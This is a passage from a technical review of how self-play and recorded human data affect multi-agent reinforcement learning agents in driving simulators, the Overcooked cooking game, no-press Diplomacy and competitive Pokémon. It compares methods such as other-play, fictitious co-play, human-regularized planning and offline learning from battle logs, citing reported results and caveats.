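The comparison with 52 days of imitation is imprecise. SMART learned from the other road users in each scenario as well as the Waymo car, so it may have trained on about five times 52 days of driving. The thirty minutes cover only the demonstrations, and self-play also used maps, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 recorded scenarios, which amount to 125 hours of traffic.

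### More scenarios or more human data

Cornelisse and colleagues also varied the number of self-play scenarios from 10 to 50,000, keeping the reward and the clones the same. The table shows the rate of at-fault collisions with replayed traffic in 200 especially difficult held-out scenarios, in which the Waymo car's path crosses many others.

| Self-play scenarios | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
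|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Adding scenarios reduced the rate much more than adding human data. Without any demonstrations, going from 10 to 10,000 scenarios cut the rate about elevenfold. Thirty minutes of demonstrations then cut it by two fifths. Extra demonstrations beyond that did little, and three hours gave worse results than thirty minutes in every row. With 30 hours, the rate was still 3.5% with 10,000 scenarios and 2.1% with 50,000. The researchers list a single random seed for training, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

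This is fairly direct evidence that variety helps. The scenarios were fixed before training began, and the other drivers were learning copies of the agent in every run, so more scenarios added variety without adding another source of change. The comparison does not separate the effect of new road layouts from that of new starting positions and goals. At-fault collisions did not clearly fall any further beyond 10,000 scenarios.

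The gain from human data on ordinary scenarios is less certain than the main results suggest. They give an at-fault collision rate of 2.1% for self-play without demonstrations, but an appendix gives 0.5–1% for 50,000 scenarios. If the appendix is right, thirty minutes of human data made little difference on ordinary scenarios. On difficult scenarios, human data still improved on ordinary self-play, but the 2.6% rate with thirty minutes of data and 50,000 scenarios was almost the same as the 2.7% for SMART, an imitation model.

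The effect of scenario count is useful in practice because a map is usually easier to get than a large set of demonstrations. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes adapting a policy to a new city through self-play on that city's maps, with no demonstrations from there.

### Traffic that does not react

Human drivers replayed from recordings follow human conventions, but they don't respond to the policy's car. They won't brake for it or move into a gap it leaves. As a result, collisions that a real driver would have prevented may count against the policy, and it never has to deal with someone changing their mind.

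Human data helped less when the difficult scenarios used reactive, rule-based cars instead of recorded ones. With 50,000 self-play scenarios, the at-fault rate was 3.8% without demonstrations, 2.8% with thirty minutes of them and 3.6% with three hours. The rule-based cars are not human either, so neither test establishes how the policy would perform among people.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies among replayed road users. These policies had at-fault collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenarios with replayed traffic, fewer than any of the self-play policies, but in 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. The researchers suggest that self-play helps by exposing the policy to partners that react and keep improving. The comparison can't separate the effect of partners reacting from the effect of their improving. Each kind of policy did best in the traffic it had trained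 with.

### From simulation to the road

Neither Gigaflow nor spiced self-play has been shown to work on a real road. Both policies receive positions and velocities directly from the simulator, so they don't have to find other vehicles in camera images. Gigaflow adds some noise and limits how many road users an agent can observe, but it doesn't model one vehicle hiding another. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say the policies need work on transfer to reality before anyone can make claims about the physical world. Cornelisse and colleagues also leave transfer to reality as an open question.

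The measured failure rates also depend heavily on the test. In replayed traffic, spiced self-play causes a collision in 0.7% of scenarios, which last 6.4 seconds on average, or about one collision every 15 minutes of driving. Gigaflow's figure of 17.5 years between failures was measured with a different policy driving among careful copies of itself, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which method is better. Neither figure predicts a crash rate on real streets.

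Sisask and colleagues still intend to put a policy on the road in Tartu, but they consider their current collision and off-road rates too high. They plan to try larger networks and explicit rewards for obeying traffic rules, possibly with human data for behaviour that is hard to write into a reward. They also say training must include hidden objects and detection errors, because a real car will never detect its surroundings as perfectly as their simulated cars do.

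## Overcooked: self-trained agents that fail with new partners

Human recordings moved the self-play drivers towards conventions that people already follow. Most research on how self-trained agents cope with unfamiliar partners uses a simpler setting, a cooking game that Carroll, Shah and colleagues based on the video game Overcooked. Their 2019 paper, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, was the first to measure clearly how poorly self-play prepares an agent to work with people.

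Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then plate it and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points, and they try to serve as many as possible before time runs out. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it.

The game has five standard layouts. In Cramped Room, the cooks mainly have to avoid bumping into each other. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop that works best if both cooks walk round it in the same direction. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to serve. In Forced Coordination, a counter divides the kitchen, so neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the central counter is quicker than carrying them round it.

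### Shared rewards and two levers

In a zero-sum game, an agent that plans for the worst case can only gain from its opponent's mistakes. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which such an agent expects 3 points and gets 7 because its opponent errs. In their matching example with a shared reward, the agent expects 8 points because it assumes its partner will play perfectly, but the partner errs and both get 1.

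A partner can also cause trouble without making any mistake, like the driver on the narrow road who has learned to keep to the other side. A game with two levers has the same payoffs. Two players each pull one lever, without talking, and score only if they choose the same one:

| | Partner pulls left | Partner pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pulls left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent pulls right | 0 | 1 |

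If two copies of an agent each pull the left lever with probability $p$, their expected reward is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is lowest at $p = 0.5$ and rises in both directions, so an agent that starts out slightly favouring one lever will learn to always pull that lever. Chance therefore determines which equilibrium the agent settles on. Game theorists call this problem equilibrium selection.

Whichever lever it learns to pull, the agent scores a perfect 1 with its own copy. If half of training runs end on each lever, it averages 0.5 with an agent from another run. More self-play would not help, because neither copy gains by switching levers on its own.

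### The first test with people

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by ordinary self-play and others in a population of three that learned together. They also recorded pairs of people playing, which gave 12 to 17 usable games per layout. For each layout, they used behavioural cloning to build two models of human play from separate halves of the data. They trained a third set of agents with one model and held back the other as a test partner for all the agents.

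The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse when paired with the held-out human model. With that partner, they struggled to match even an agent trained only to imitate human play. The agents that had trained with a human model did far better.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for its human partner to serve from it while the partner was filling the other pot. In Coordination Ring, it usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way.

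The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agents trained with a human model scored higher than both alternatives in three layouts and about as high as the better alternative in the other two. These agents' overall lead was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, including many in which participants seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. When they kept the uncooperative games in, the lead over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the evidence is a little weaker than the headline result suggests.

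They also considered that training with the human model might help simply because it behaves more randomly than a self-play agent and so exposes the agent to more situations, whether or not it resembles a person. They doubted this because a planning program, which can work out a plan from any situation, showed the same drop when its partner didn't play as expected. But they suggested testing the explanation by training one agent across many layouts, which other researchers later did.

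### Matching agents from separate training runs

Tests with people are slow and expensive. A cheaper check is to train the same method several times from different random starting points and pair up agents from different runs. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure based on this idea, joint policy correlation. They fill in a table where each row is a first player from one run and each column is a second player from one run. The diagonal holds the scores of players that trained together, and the other cells hold the scores of strangers. If $\bar{D}$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar{O}$ the average elsewhere, the share of the reward lost with strangers is

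$$\frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

In the lever game, this is 50%. Lanctot and colleagues found that agents also overfitted to their training partners in grid games that were not purely cooperative, and overfitted more when they could see less of their surroundings.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on the cooking game by pairing ten self-play agents from separate runs. The last column applies the formula above to the agents' scores.

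| Layout | With own copy | With strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 1% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 31% |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 55% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 64% |

Scores varied widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. In Counter Circuit, some pairs of agents that had not trained together scored as well as those agents did with copies of themselves, while other pairs failed completely.

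An agent with a small loss may still work badly with people, because all the runs may have learned the same habits. Gessler and colleagues tried the agents from Carroll and colleagues' public demonstration in Cramped Room, the simplest layout. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

### Other-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked how an agent should act when it cannot know which of several equivalent conventions a stranger will follow. In their example, two players each choose one of ten levers. Nine of the levers give 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine. Two agents trained separately this way will match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score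 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one that stands out.

Other-play trains agents to find such choices by scrambling the labels. The experimenter first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of renaming its situations and actions that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, these are the 362,880 ways of reordering the nine equal levers. During training, each copy of the agent plays under its own randomly chosen renaming, so the copies cannot agree on a particular lever among the nine. The training objective is

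$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of renamings, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the policies for the two players, and $J$ is their expected reward. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $q$ scores $0.9q^2 + (1-q)^2/9$, which is highest when $q = 1$. With only two equal levers, however, the objective is 0.5 whatever the agent does, because nothing distinguishes one lever from the other.

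Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. Earlier self-trained agents had learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a code that a new partner would not understand. Agents trained by other-play scored higher than ordinary self-play agents when paired with separately trained partners and, in a preliminary test, with people.

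Other-play applies domain randomization to the partner. The renamings follow a fixed distribution from the first episode, so they add variety without adding another source of change. However, someone has to identify the symmetries in advance, and Gessler and colleagues point out that in Overcooked these differ from layout to layout. Many rival conventions are also not related by symmetry. For example, if the pots are all on one side of a kitchen, no renaming turns walking clockwise into walking anticlockwise.

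### Fictitious co-play

Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, does not need a list of symmetries. The experimenter first trains several self-play agents separately and saves copies of each at different points in training. The separate runs supply different conventions, and the early copies serve as clumsy partners. The experimenter then freezes the whole collection and trains a new agent to score as well as possible with partners drawn from it:

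$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim P}\; J(\pi, \pi_i)$$

Here $P$ is the frozen collection. Strouse and colleagues found that the new agent scored higher than self-play agents, agents from a population that learned together, and agents trained with a human model. It did so with both held-out agents and people, who also strongly preferred it as a partner. So an agent can learn to work with people without any human data, although the agents trained with a human model learned from a behavioural clone, which is only a rough imitation of a person.

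Training with the frozen collection of partners gave better results than training in the population that learned together, where partners kept changing. The drone racers that learned together also had trouble with unfamiliar opponents. The frozen collection probably contained a wider range of conventions and skill, so its better results don't show that keeping partners fixed is better in itself. They do show that an agent can learn to cope with new partners without its training partners continuing to learn.

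The collection only covers partners that try to maximize the score, because varying the random starting point does not produce partners with different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, and a person who prefers to cook with tomatoes. The fictitious co-play agent ignored this preference and added onions to the tomato soup, which made the soup worthless.

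Later methods try to make the partners more varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) tested one of these methods, CoMeDi, with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Of the four agents tested, only CoMeDi beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner, though the margin was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

### One partner in many kitchens

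Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept ordinary self-play and varied the kitchen instead of adding partners. Their program starts from the walls of one of the five standard layouts, scatters the pots, onions, plates and serving counters, and sometimes rotates the result. It always leaves the essential items within reach and can make about $10^{17}$ different kitchens.

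They first tried the idea on an open grid with no walls. Two agents start on opposite sides and earn points for as long as they stand on two different target squares. In a harder version with two pairs of targets, there are four equally good ways for the agents to arrange themselves. Jha and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs and got these scores, where 1 is the maximum:

| Training | On the fixed grid | On new grids |
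|---|---|---|
| Self-play on the fixed grid | 0.083 | 0.004 |
| Population of partners on the fixed grid | 0.251 | 0.005 |
| Self-play on random grids | 0.404 | 0.446 |

The agents trained on random grids did best on the fixed grid, even though they had never seen it. With only one pair of targets, they had scored 0.931 on that grid, so varying the grid helped much less when more conventions were available.

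In Overcooked, Jha and colleagues trained every method for 3 billion steps, and ordinary self-play, fictitious co-play and the new method used the same network and learning algorithm. In both ordinary self-play and the new method, the agent's only partner was a copy that kept changing as it learned, so the two differed only in whether the agent trained in one kitchen or many. Comparing them therefore gives unusually good evidence for training in varied kitchens. The single-kitchen agents also had an advantage, because they were tested in the kitchen they had trained in, while the many-kitchen agents had never seen any of the five standard layouts.

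Despite this, the many-kitchen agents averaged 131 points with unfamiliar partners across the five layouts, more than any single-kitchen method. On 100 new kitchens, agents trained with fictitious co-play scored no points, which is less surprising because each had trained in only one kitchen.

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people to play in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The many-kitchen agents scored significantly higher with people than fictitious co-play did, but lower than E3T, a single-kitchen method. E3T agents learn by self-play with a partner that sometimes acts at random, and they learn to predict what the partner will do. However, people rated the many-kitchen agents the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and collided with them least often. The researchers think these agents yield to people even when this lowers their score.

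So varying the kitchen led to higher scores and better ratings from people than one well-known way of varying the partner. On score alone, adding noise to a single partner in the right kitchen did even better.

### Conventions or unfamiliar situations

Practising in new kitchens helps agents work with new partners. Gessler and colleagues suggest this is because most failures in Overcooked happen when a new partner leads the agent into a situation it has never seen, rather than because the two follow conflicting conventions.

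They demonstrate the difference with a guessing game. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons to light a numbered bulb. The number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so the second player can guess correctly without the two agreeing on a button in advance. Self-play agents still fail with new partners because each guesser has learned only about the few bulbs its training partner lights.

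To test the explanation in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues had agents from separate runs play together and saved every tenth situation that arose. Each agent then continued ordinary self-play, but started its games from situations drawn at random from this store. The researchers refilled the store ten times during training but kept the total number of training steps the same. The agents never trained with strangers, yet the loss with strangers fell from 64% to 24% in Counter Circuit, from 55% to 26% in Coordination Ring and from 31% to 4% in Forced Coordination.

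Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. Their evidence is strong for Forced Coordination. In the other two layouts, about a quarter of the reward was still missing, so there may be real clashes of convention, such as agents walking round the ring in opposite directions. All ten agents also drew their starting situations from the same store, which may have made their habits more similar. The researchers did not test these agents with people.

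Their explanation fits the success of the many-kitchen agents, which have to handle a much wider range of situations. It also raises again the possibility, which Carroll and colleagues had doubted, that training with a human model helps partly by exposing the agent to more situations.

### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

OvercookedV2, the new version of the game, makes it harder for agents to succeed without coordinating. Agents see only the area around them, and the recipe varies. In most of the new layouts, one cook can see the recipe and the other has to discover it. The table shows results for the simpler version of each of three kinds of kitchen. In the first, a cook can press a button that displays the recipe but loses points for doing so. In the second, the cooks learn whether a soup was correct only after they deliver it, so they have to work out a code as they play. In the third,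 a cook has to infer the recipe from what its partner puts in the pot. Each cell gives an agent's score with its own copy, then its score with partners it hasn't trained with. Wrong deliveries can make a score negative.

| Training | Recipe button | Feedback on delivery | Partner's cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play from stored situations | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
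| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Self-play agents often invent a code, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the middle counter, and new partners misread it. Starting training episodes from stored situations helps a lot in the third kitchen but does not solve the other two. Fictitious co-play's score drops the least with new partners, mainly because it scores so little with its own copy. Gessler and colleagues trained it with a fairly small collection of partners and think a larger one might do better.

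In the second kitchen, the agent has to learn its current partner's code during the game, because no fixed convention works there, however many partners the agent has trained with. None of the four methods did this reliably.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

Jha and colleagues combined both kinds of variety by adding E3T's noisy partner to their many-kitchen training, but the average score with new partners on the five standard layouts fell from 131 to 28. They suggest the combination needs a larger network and longer training.

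Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, had more success by applying fictitious co-play across many kitchens. They trained six self-play agents on randomly generated kitchens and froze early, middle and late copies of each. They then trained a new agent with these partners, also in random kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like after the next step, which requires it to anticipate the partner's move to some extent.

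They first tested it in a simpler game, where two agents must meet at one of two goals. The original many-kitchen method did well with new goal positions but worse with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as the combined method. Varying the environment therefore doesn't always stop self-play agents from forming private conventions.

73 people played Overcooked with six kinds of agent in one of two standard layouts. The combined method scored significantly higher than all the others, including the original many-kitchen method, fictitious co-play and CoMeDi, although it had never trained in those layouts. People also rated it the most adaptable.

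It is less clear how much of this success comes from varied partners. The new agent also had the prediction task, and removing it clearly lowered the agent's scores with unfamiliar partners. Training the partners also takes extra computation, since each agent needs 3 billion steps. The partners were not unusually varied either. They scored 0.299 on a measure of how differently partners act in the same situations, averaged over the standard layouts, compared with 0.309 for fictitious co-play and 0.429 for CoMeDi.

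In other work from 2026, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports that practice with varied, imperfect partners reduced collisions with people in the original game. *Beyond Partner Diversity*, also from 2026, includes teams of three and uses layouts where good scores are supposed to require working together. One of these layouts is Asymmetric Advantages, where Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents scored no worse with unfamiliar partners, so a high score there is weak evidence of coordination. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing their combined method on newer, more complex benchmarks with hidden information, such as OvercookedV2.

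## Diplomacy and Pokémon: learning from the recorded games of a player community

Carroll and colleagues built their models of human cooks from a small number of recorded games, whereas the communities that play Diplomacy and Pokémon online have left records of hundreds of thousands. These archives include beginners and experts, many styles of play, real mistakes, and strategies that went in and out of fashion. Copies of one agent are unlikely to produce all of that variety. But a recording, like replayed traffic, cannot respond to the agent. If the agent tries something nobody tried in that position, the archive doesn't show how other players would respond. Researchers have therefore combined recordings with self-play, in which other players do respond, though not necessarily as people would.

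### Alliances without talking

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 wins. Each turn, the players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, carry another unit across water, or support another unit, including another player's. In the no-press version the players cannot talk, so they can propose an alliance only through their orders.

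If nobody wins, a player with $C_i$ centres scores $C_i^2 / \sum_j C_j^2$. A player with 10 centres scores 51% if the other six players have 4 each. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3%.

In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DipNet to imitate the players in more than 150,000 human games. Most later Diplomacy programs also started from human games. DORA, the agent Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, instead started from random play and learned only by self-play. On each turn, one network proposes orders for every player and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. The program computes an approximate equilibrium for that turn, plays it, and trains both networks on the result. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of orders, so the program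 also tries small local changes to the proposed orders and keeps those that do better.

### Superhuman with two players, ordinary with seven

A popular variant of Diplomacy has only two players, France and Austria, and is zero-sum. DORA played 26 games of it against top human players, who could practise against DORA as much as they liked beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, which is a much harder side to play. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. Like KataGo, DORA was still easy to exploit despite its strength. An adversary trained against a frozen copy of it won 90.5% of games.

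Bakhtin and colleagues ran seven-player games with one copy of one agent and six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The "human start" agent began with networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play, but the network that proposed its orders stayed fixed during self-play.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
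|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human start | 2.2% |

DORA does very well when it is in the majority and badly when it is alone, even among agents trained by the same method. Bakhtin and colleagues explain this by the game's many equilibria, the same problem as with the two levers. If two allies want to take a province, either one can attack while the other supports, but the support works only if it matches the attack exactly. A newcomer who expects the other arrangement wastes the turn and faces neighbours who cooperate with each other.

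Self-play could succeed without human data in the two-player variant because there are no allies to coordinate with. The scores alone don't prove this explanation, since some of DORA's losses may come from landing in unfamiliar positions, as Gessler and colleagues found for Overcooked. DORA could also compete with at least one agent trained on human games, scoring 22.8% among six copies of DipNet.

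### Varying the strength of the human anchor

A year later Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, changed DORA's method so that self-play stayed close to human play. They first trained a clone on human games, written $\tau$, and kept it fixed as an anchor. When the program plans a turn, each player $i$ maximizes

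$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of the other six. The penalty is similar to the one used for the driving policies, but with the two policies in the opposite order. It is especially severe on orders that the clone would almost never give. Once the planning has settled, the probability of a set of orders $a$ is roughly proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$ is the score the player can expect from it.

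Suppose that in some position the clone supports its neighbour 90% of the time and attacks it 10% of the time, and that attacking is worth an extra 0.02 points. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the player attacks 12% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it attacks 45% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.001$ it almost always attacks. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the player therefore follows human habit less and chooses the higher-scoring move more often.

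The new agent, Diplodocus, treats the other players as a mixture of these types. In the games its designers ran, it assumed that each player's $\lambda$ was equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and it used 0.0001 for its own orders. It therefore looks for strong orders that work whether a neighbour is calculating or conventional. It used larger values on the opening turn so that its openings looked more human.

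This produces a range of opponents from a single clone, much as Gigaflow's random reward weights produce a range of drivers from one network. But every type leans towards the same average of human play, so no value of $\lambda$ represents a player with an unusual but consistent style well.

### Starting from human play or staying near it

Bakhtin and colleagues tested several agents with the same network design in games against a mixed group of programs. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%. An agent that started from human play and then trained by ordinary self-play scored 15%, barely more than DORA's 13%. Keeping that agent's order-proposing network fixed during self-play raised the score to 20%. Starting from human play therefore helped little unless training also kept the agent close to it. Without that constraint, the agents' moves became less like human moves as training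 went on.

The test group favours Diplodocus, since five of its eight programs planned their moves by the same method. A tournament with people is better evidence. Sixty-two people played 200 games, each with six humans and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one.

The version of Diplodocus trained with the stronger anchor averaged 27% and ranked first of the 43 participants with at least five games. The other version averaged 26% and ranked third, behind a person with 25% over 13 games. DORA averaged 13%, about an equal share, and ranked 32nd. A fourth program, trained to play the best reply to the clone, averaged 23% and ranked sixth. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to the clone, which blunders more than people do. But the standard errors are about four points, so the results do not clearly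 distinguish Diplodocus from this program or from the best humans. The evidence that Diplodocus outperformed DORA is much stronger.

Three experts also reviewed games without knowing which program had played. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which version. One called the version with the weaker anchor "very weak". They criticized DORA for starting fights with too many neighbours. One thought DORA did not allow for players being vindictive instead of always making their best move. DORA could not have learned to do so by playing copies of itself, because they always calculate.

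### Rebuilding a player's view of a Pokémon battle

In competitive Pokémon, two players each build a team of creatures and battle with them. On each turn, both players choose at the same time whether to attack or switch creatures, and much of the opponent's team stays hidden until it is used in the battle. Most people play on the website Pokémon Showdown, which keeps logs of the battles.

The logs record battles as a spectator saw them, but an agent has to learn from what a player knew. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, built a system called Metamon that reconstructs a player's view from each log. It replays the battle, records everything revealed about each team, and fills in the rest using the community's statistics on how people build teams. It then takes one player's point of view, showing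 that player's full team and hiding whatever the opponent had not yet revealed. Metamon discards battles that it cannot reconstruct reliably. The resulting dataset contains 475,000 battles from 2014 to September 2024, each seen from both sides. They cover the four oldest generations of the game, which reveal the least about the opponent.

Training is offline, meaning that the agent learns from a fixed set of records instead of playing. The main part of the loss is

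$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(h,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid h)\,\big]$$

where $h$ is the history of the battle so far and $a$ is the move the player made. With $w = 1$ for every move, this is behavioural cloning. The reinforcement learning versions also train a second network, the critic, to predict how well each move will turn out. One version gives more weight to moves that the critic rates above the policy's usual choice, and another ignores all the rest. The agent can thus learn from a weak player's good moves without copying the bad ones.

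Some versions also reward the policy for choosing any move the critic rates highly, including moves nobody made. This is riskier because if the critic overrates one of those moves, the archive has no games that would expose the error.

### What self-play added to the archive

Grigsby and colleagues entered their agents anonymously in Showdown's ranked battles from December 2024 to March 2025. The best agent trained only on human battles had an estimated 41–58% chance of beating a randomly chosen player, depending on the Pokémon generation.

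The researchers then had a mixture of their agents battle each other on a private server, added those battles to the human ones, and retrained. The final dataset held about 5 million recorded viewpoints, only about a million of them from people. The chance of winning rose to 64–80%, which put the final agent in the top 10% of active accounts, and it briefly reached 31st place in the world in the first generation's main format. The final agent also used a different training objective and 50,000 newer human replays. The choice of objective had made little difference on human data alone, so the self-play battles probably account for most of the gain.

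The kind of self-play also mattered. The useful battles used deliberately unrealistic teams and a mixture of opponents. These were meant to expose the agent to many more situations without changing its predictions about human players, since an odd team is an immediate sign that the opponent is not an ordinary player. The researchers also had an agent battle recent versions of itself with realistic teams until the dataset was equally large. The resulting agent was much better against its predecessor but improved inconsistently against people. According to Grigsby and colleagues, its battles showed that it played as if its human opponents were copies of its earlier self.

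This is useful evidence that variety matters more than realism in the added data, although the teams and the opponents changed together. It also shows how self-play data can undo some of the benefit of recorded human games. The human battles were still in the dataset, but after training on enough realistic battles between copies of itself, the agent played against people as if they were copies too.

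### More teams, less skill with each

An agent may still depend on the particular teams it trained with. Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VGC-Bench*, using the official tournament format, VGC, in which each player brings six creatures, chooses four for the battle and commands two at a time. They estimate that about $10^{139}$ teams are possible.

They collected over 330,000 human games and trained a clone to imitate players rated at least 1,200. They then ran three kinds of self-play, in which the agent played against its latest copy, an even mixture of its past versions, or an equilibrium mixture of them. They ran each kind both from scratch and starting from the clone. The table lists the Elo rating of the agent trained from scratch, then that of the agent started from the clone. Ratings are comparable only within a row.

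| Teams in training | Latest copy | Past versions | Equilibrium mixture | Clone alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,681 / 1,721 | 1,717 / 1,768 | 1,573 / 1,627 | 1,463 |
| 3 | 1,631 / 1,736 | 1,609 / 1,689 | 1,523 / 1,708 | 1,370 |
| 10 | 1,634 / 1,692 | 1,604 / 1,730 | 1,562 / 1,743 | 1,444 |
| 30 | 1,508 / 1,612 | 1,538 / 1,647 | 1,514 / 1,642 | 1,361 |

Starting self-play from the clone helped in every comparison, by an average of 48 points with one team and 114 to 123 points with more teams. The clone alone was weaker than a simple rule-based player, so it was useful as a better starting point for self-play. This starting point may matter more with many teams because each team calls for different tactics, which an agent starting from scratch has to discover separately. No choice of self-play opponent was consistently best.

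Angliss and colleagues then had the highest-rated agent from each row play the one-team agent. The agents used the single team they had all trained with, and then four teams that none of them had seen.

| Teams in training | Wins against the one-team agent, familiar team | New teams |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 45% |
| 10 | 17% | 66% |
| 30 | 8% | 67% |

Training on more teams made the agent much worse with any one of them but better with new ones. The experimenters chose the teams before training, so the benefit comes from variety and not from teams changing during training. The benefit did not clearly grow beyond ten teams, and the 30-team agent lost to the 10-team agent in 55% of games with new teams. The agents in the middle two rows also used different kinds of self-play. The one-team and 30-team agents both started from the clone and trained against past versions of themselves, so comparing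 those two better isolates the effect of the number of teams.

None of this protected the agents from an adversary. Each of the four lost about 100% of games to an opponent that started from the clone and trained for 3 million steps. The one-team agent beat an intermediate human player five times out of five and an advanced player twice out of five, and it won some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. But strong players learned to beat it after enough games in a row.

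*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) has since added search to this approach. Its agent started from a policy trained to imitate play in public replays, then trained by self-play with hundreds of human-built teams, and it computes an approximate equilibrium at every decision. It won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches on Showdown and reached the format's top 500. Human data alone does not explain this result, since the policy network without search lost even to a shallow search with a simple scoring rule.

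*The PokeAgent Challenge* (2025) describes a Pokémon competition at the NeurIPS conference. The organizers released more than 20 million recorded battles, most of them synthetic, along with baseline agents. More than 100 teams took part across two tracks, one for battles and one for finishing the role-playing game quickly. The results showed large gaps between general-purpose language models and specialized reinforcement learning agents. Competition entries differ in too many ways for the results to show how much the human records contributed.

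### Ten years of fashions in one shuffled archive

Play changes over the course of the Pokémon archive, as players copy successful teams and others build teams to beat them. But Metamon's training treats battles from all ten years as one pool. Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes past teams and playing styles match today's, and write, "This is false, but it may be close enough". The assumption is safer for the old generations they studied, where players have had over 15 years to work out what is good. Because the battles are pooled, the human part of the data is varied but stationary for the learner, as are AlphaStar's replays and the fixed human anchor in Diplodocus.

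Players on a live ladder do respond to the agent. They can watch its battles, notice a habit and prepare for it, as the strong players did against Angliss and colleagues' agent. Yu reports that opponents who meet his agent repeatedly first learn to predict which four creatures it will choose. But these agents were frozen while they played, so the players' responses made the test harder and the agents learned nothing from them.

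Retraining on the ladder's new battles would let the agent learn from how people respond to its moves. Grigsby and colleagues considered this, but people produced new battles too slowly for it to make a significant difference within one project, so they used self-play to speed up the process. Their experiment therefore does not show how training alongside a changing community would affect the agent.

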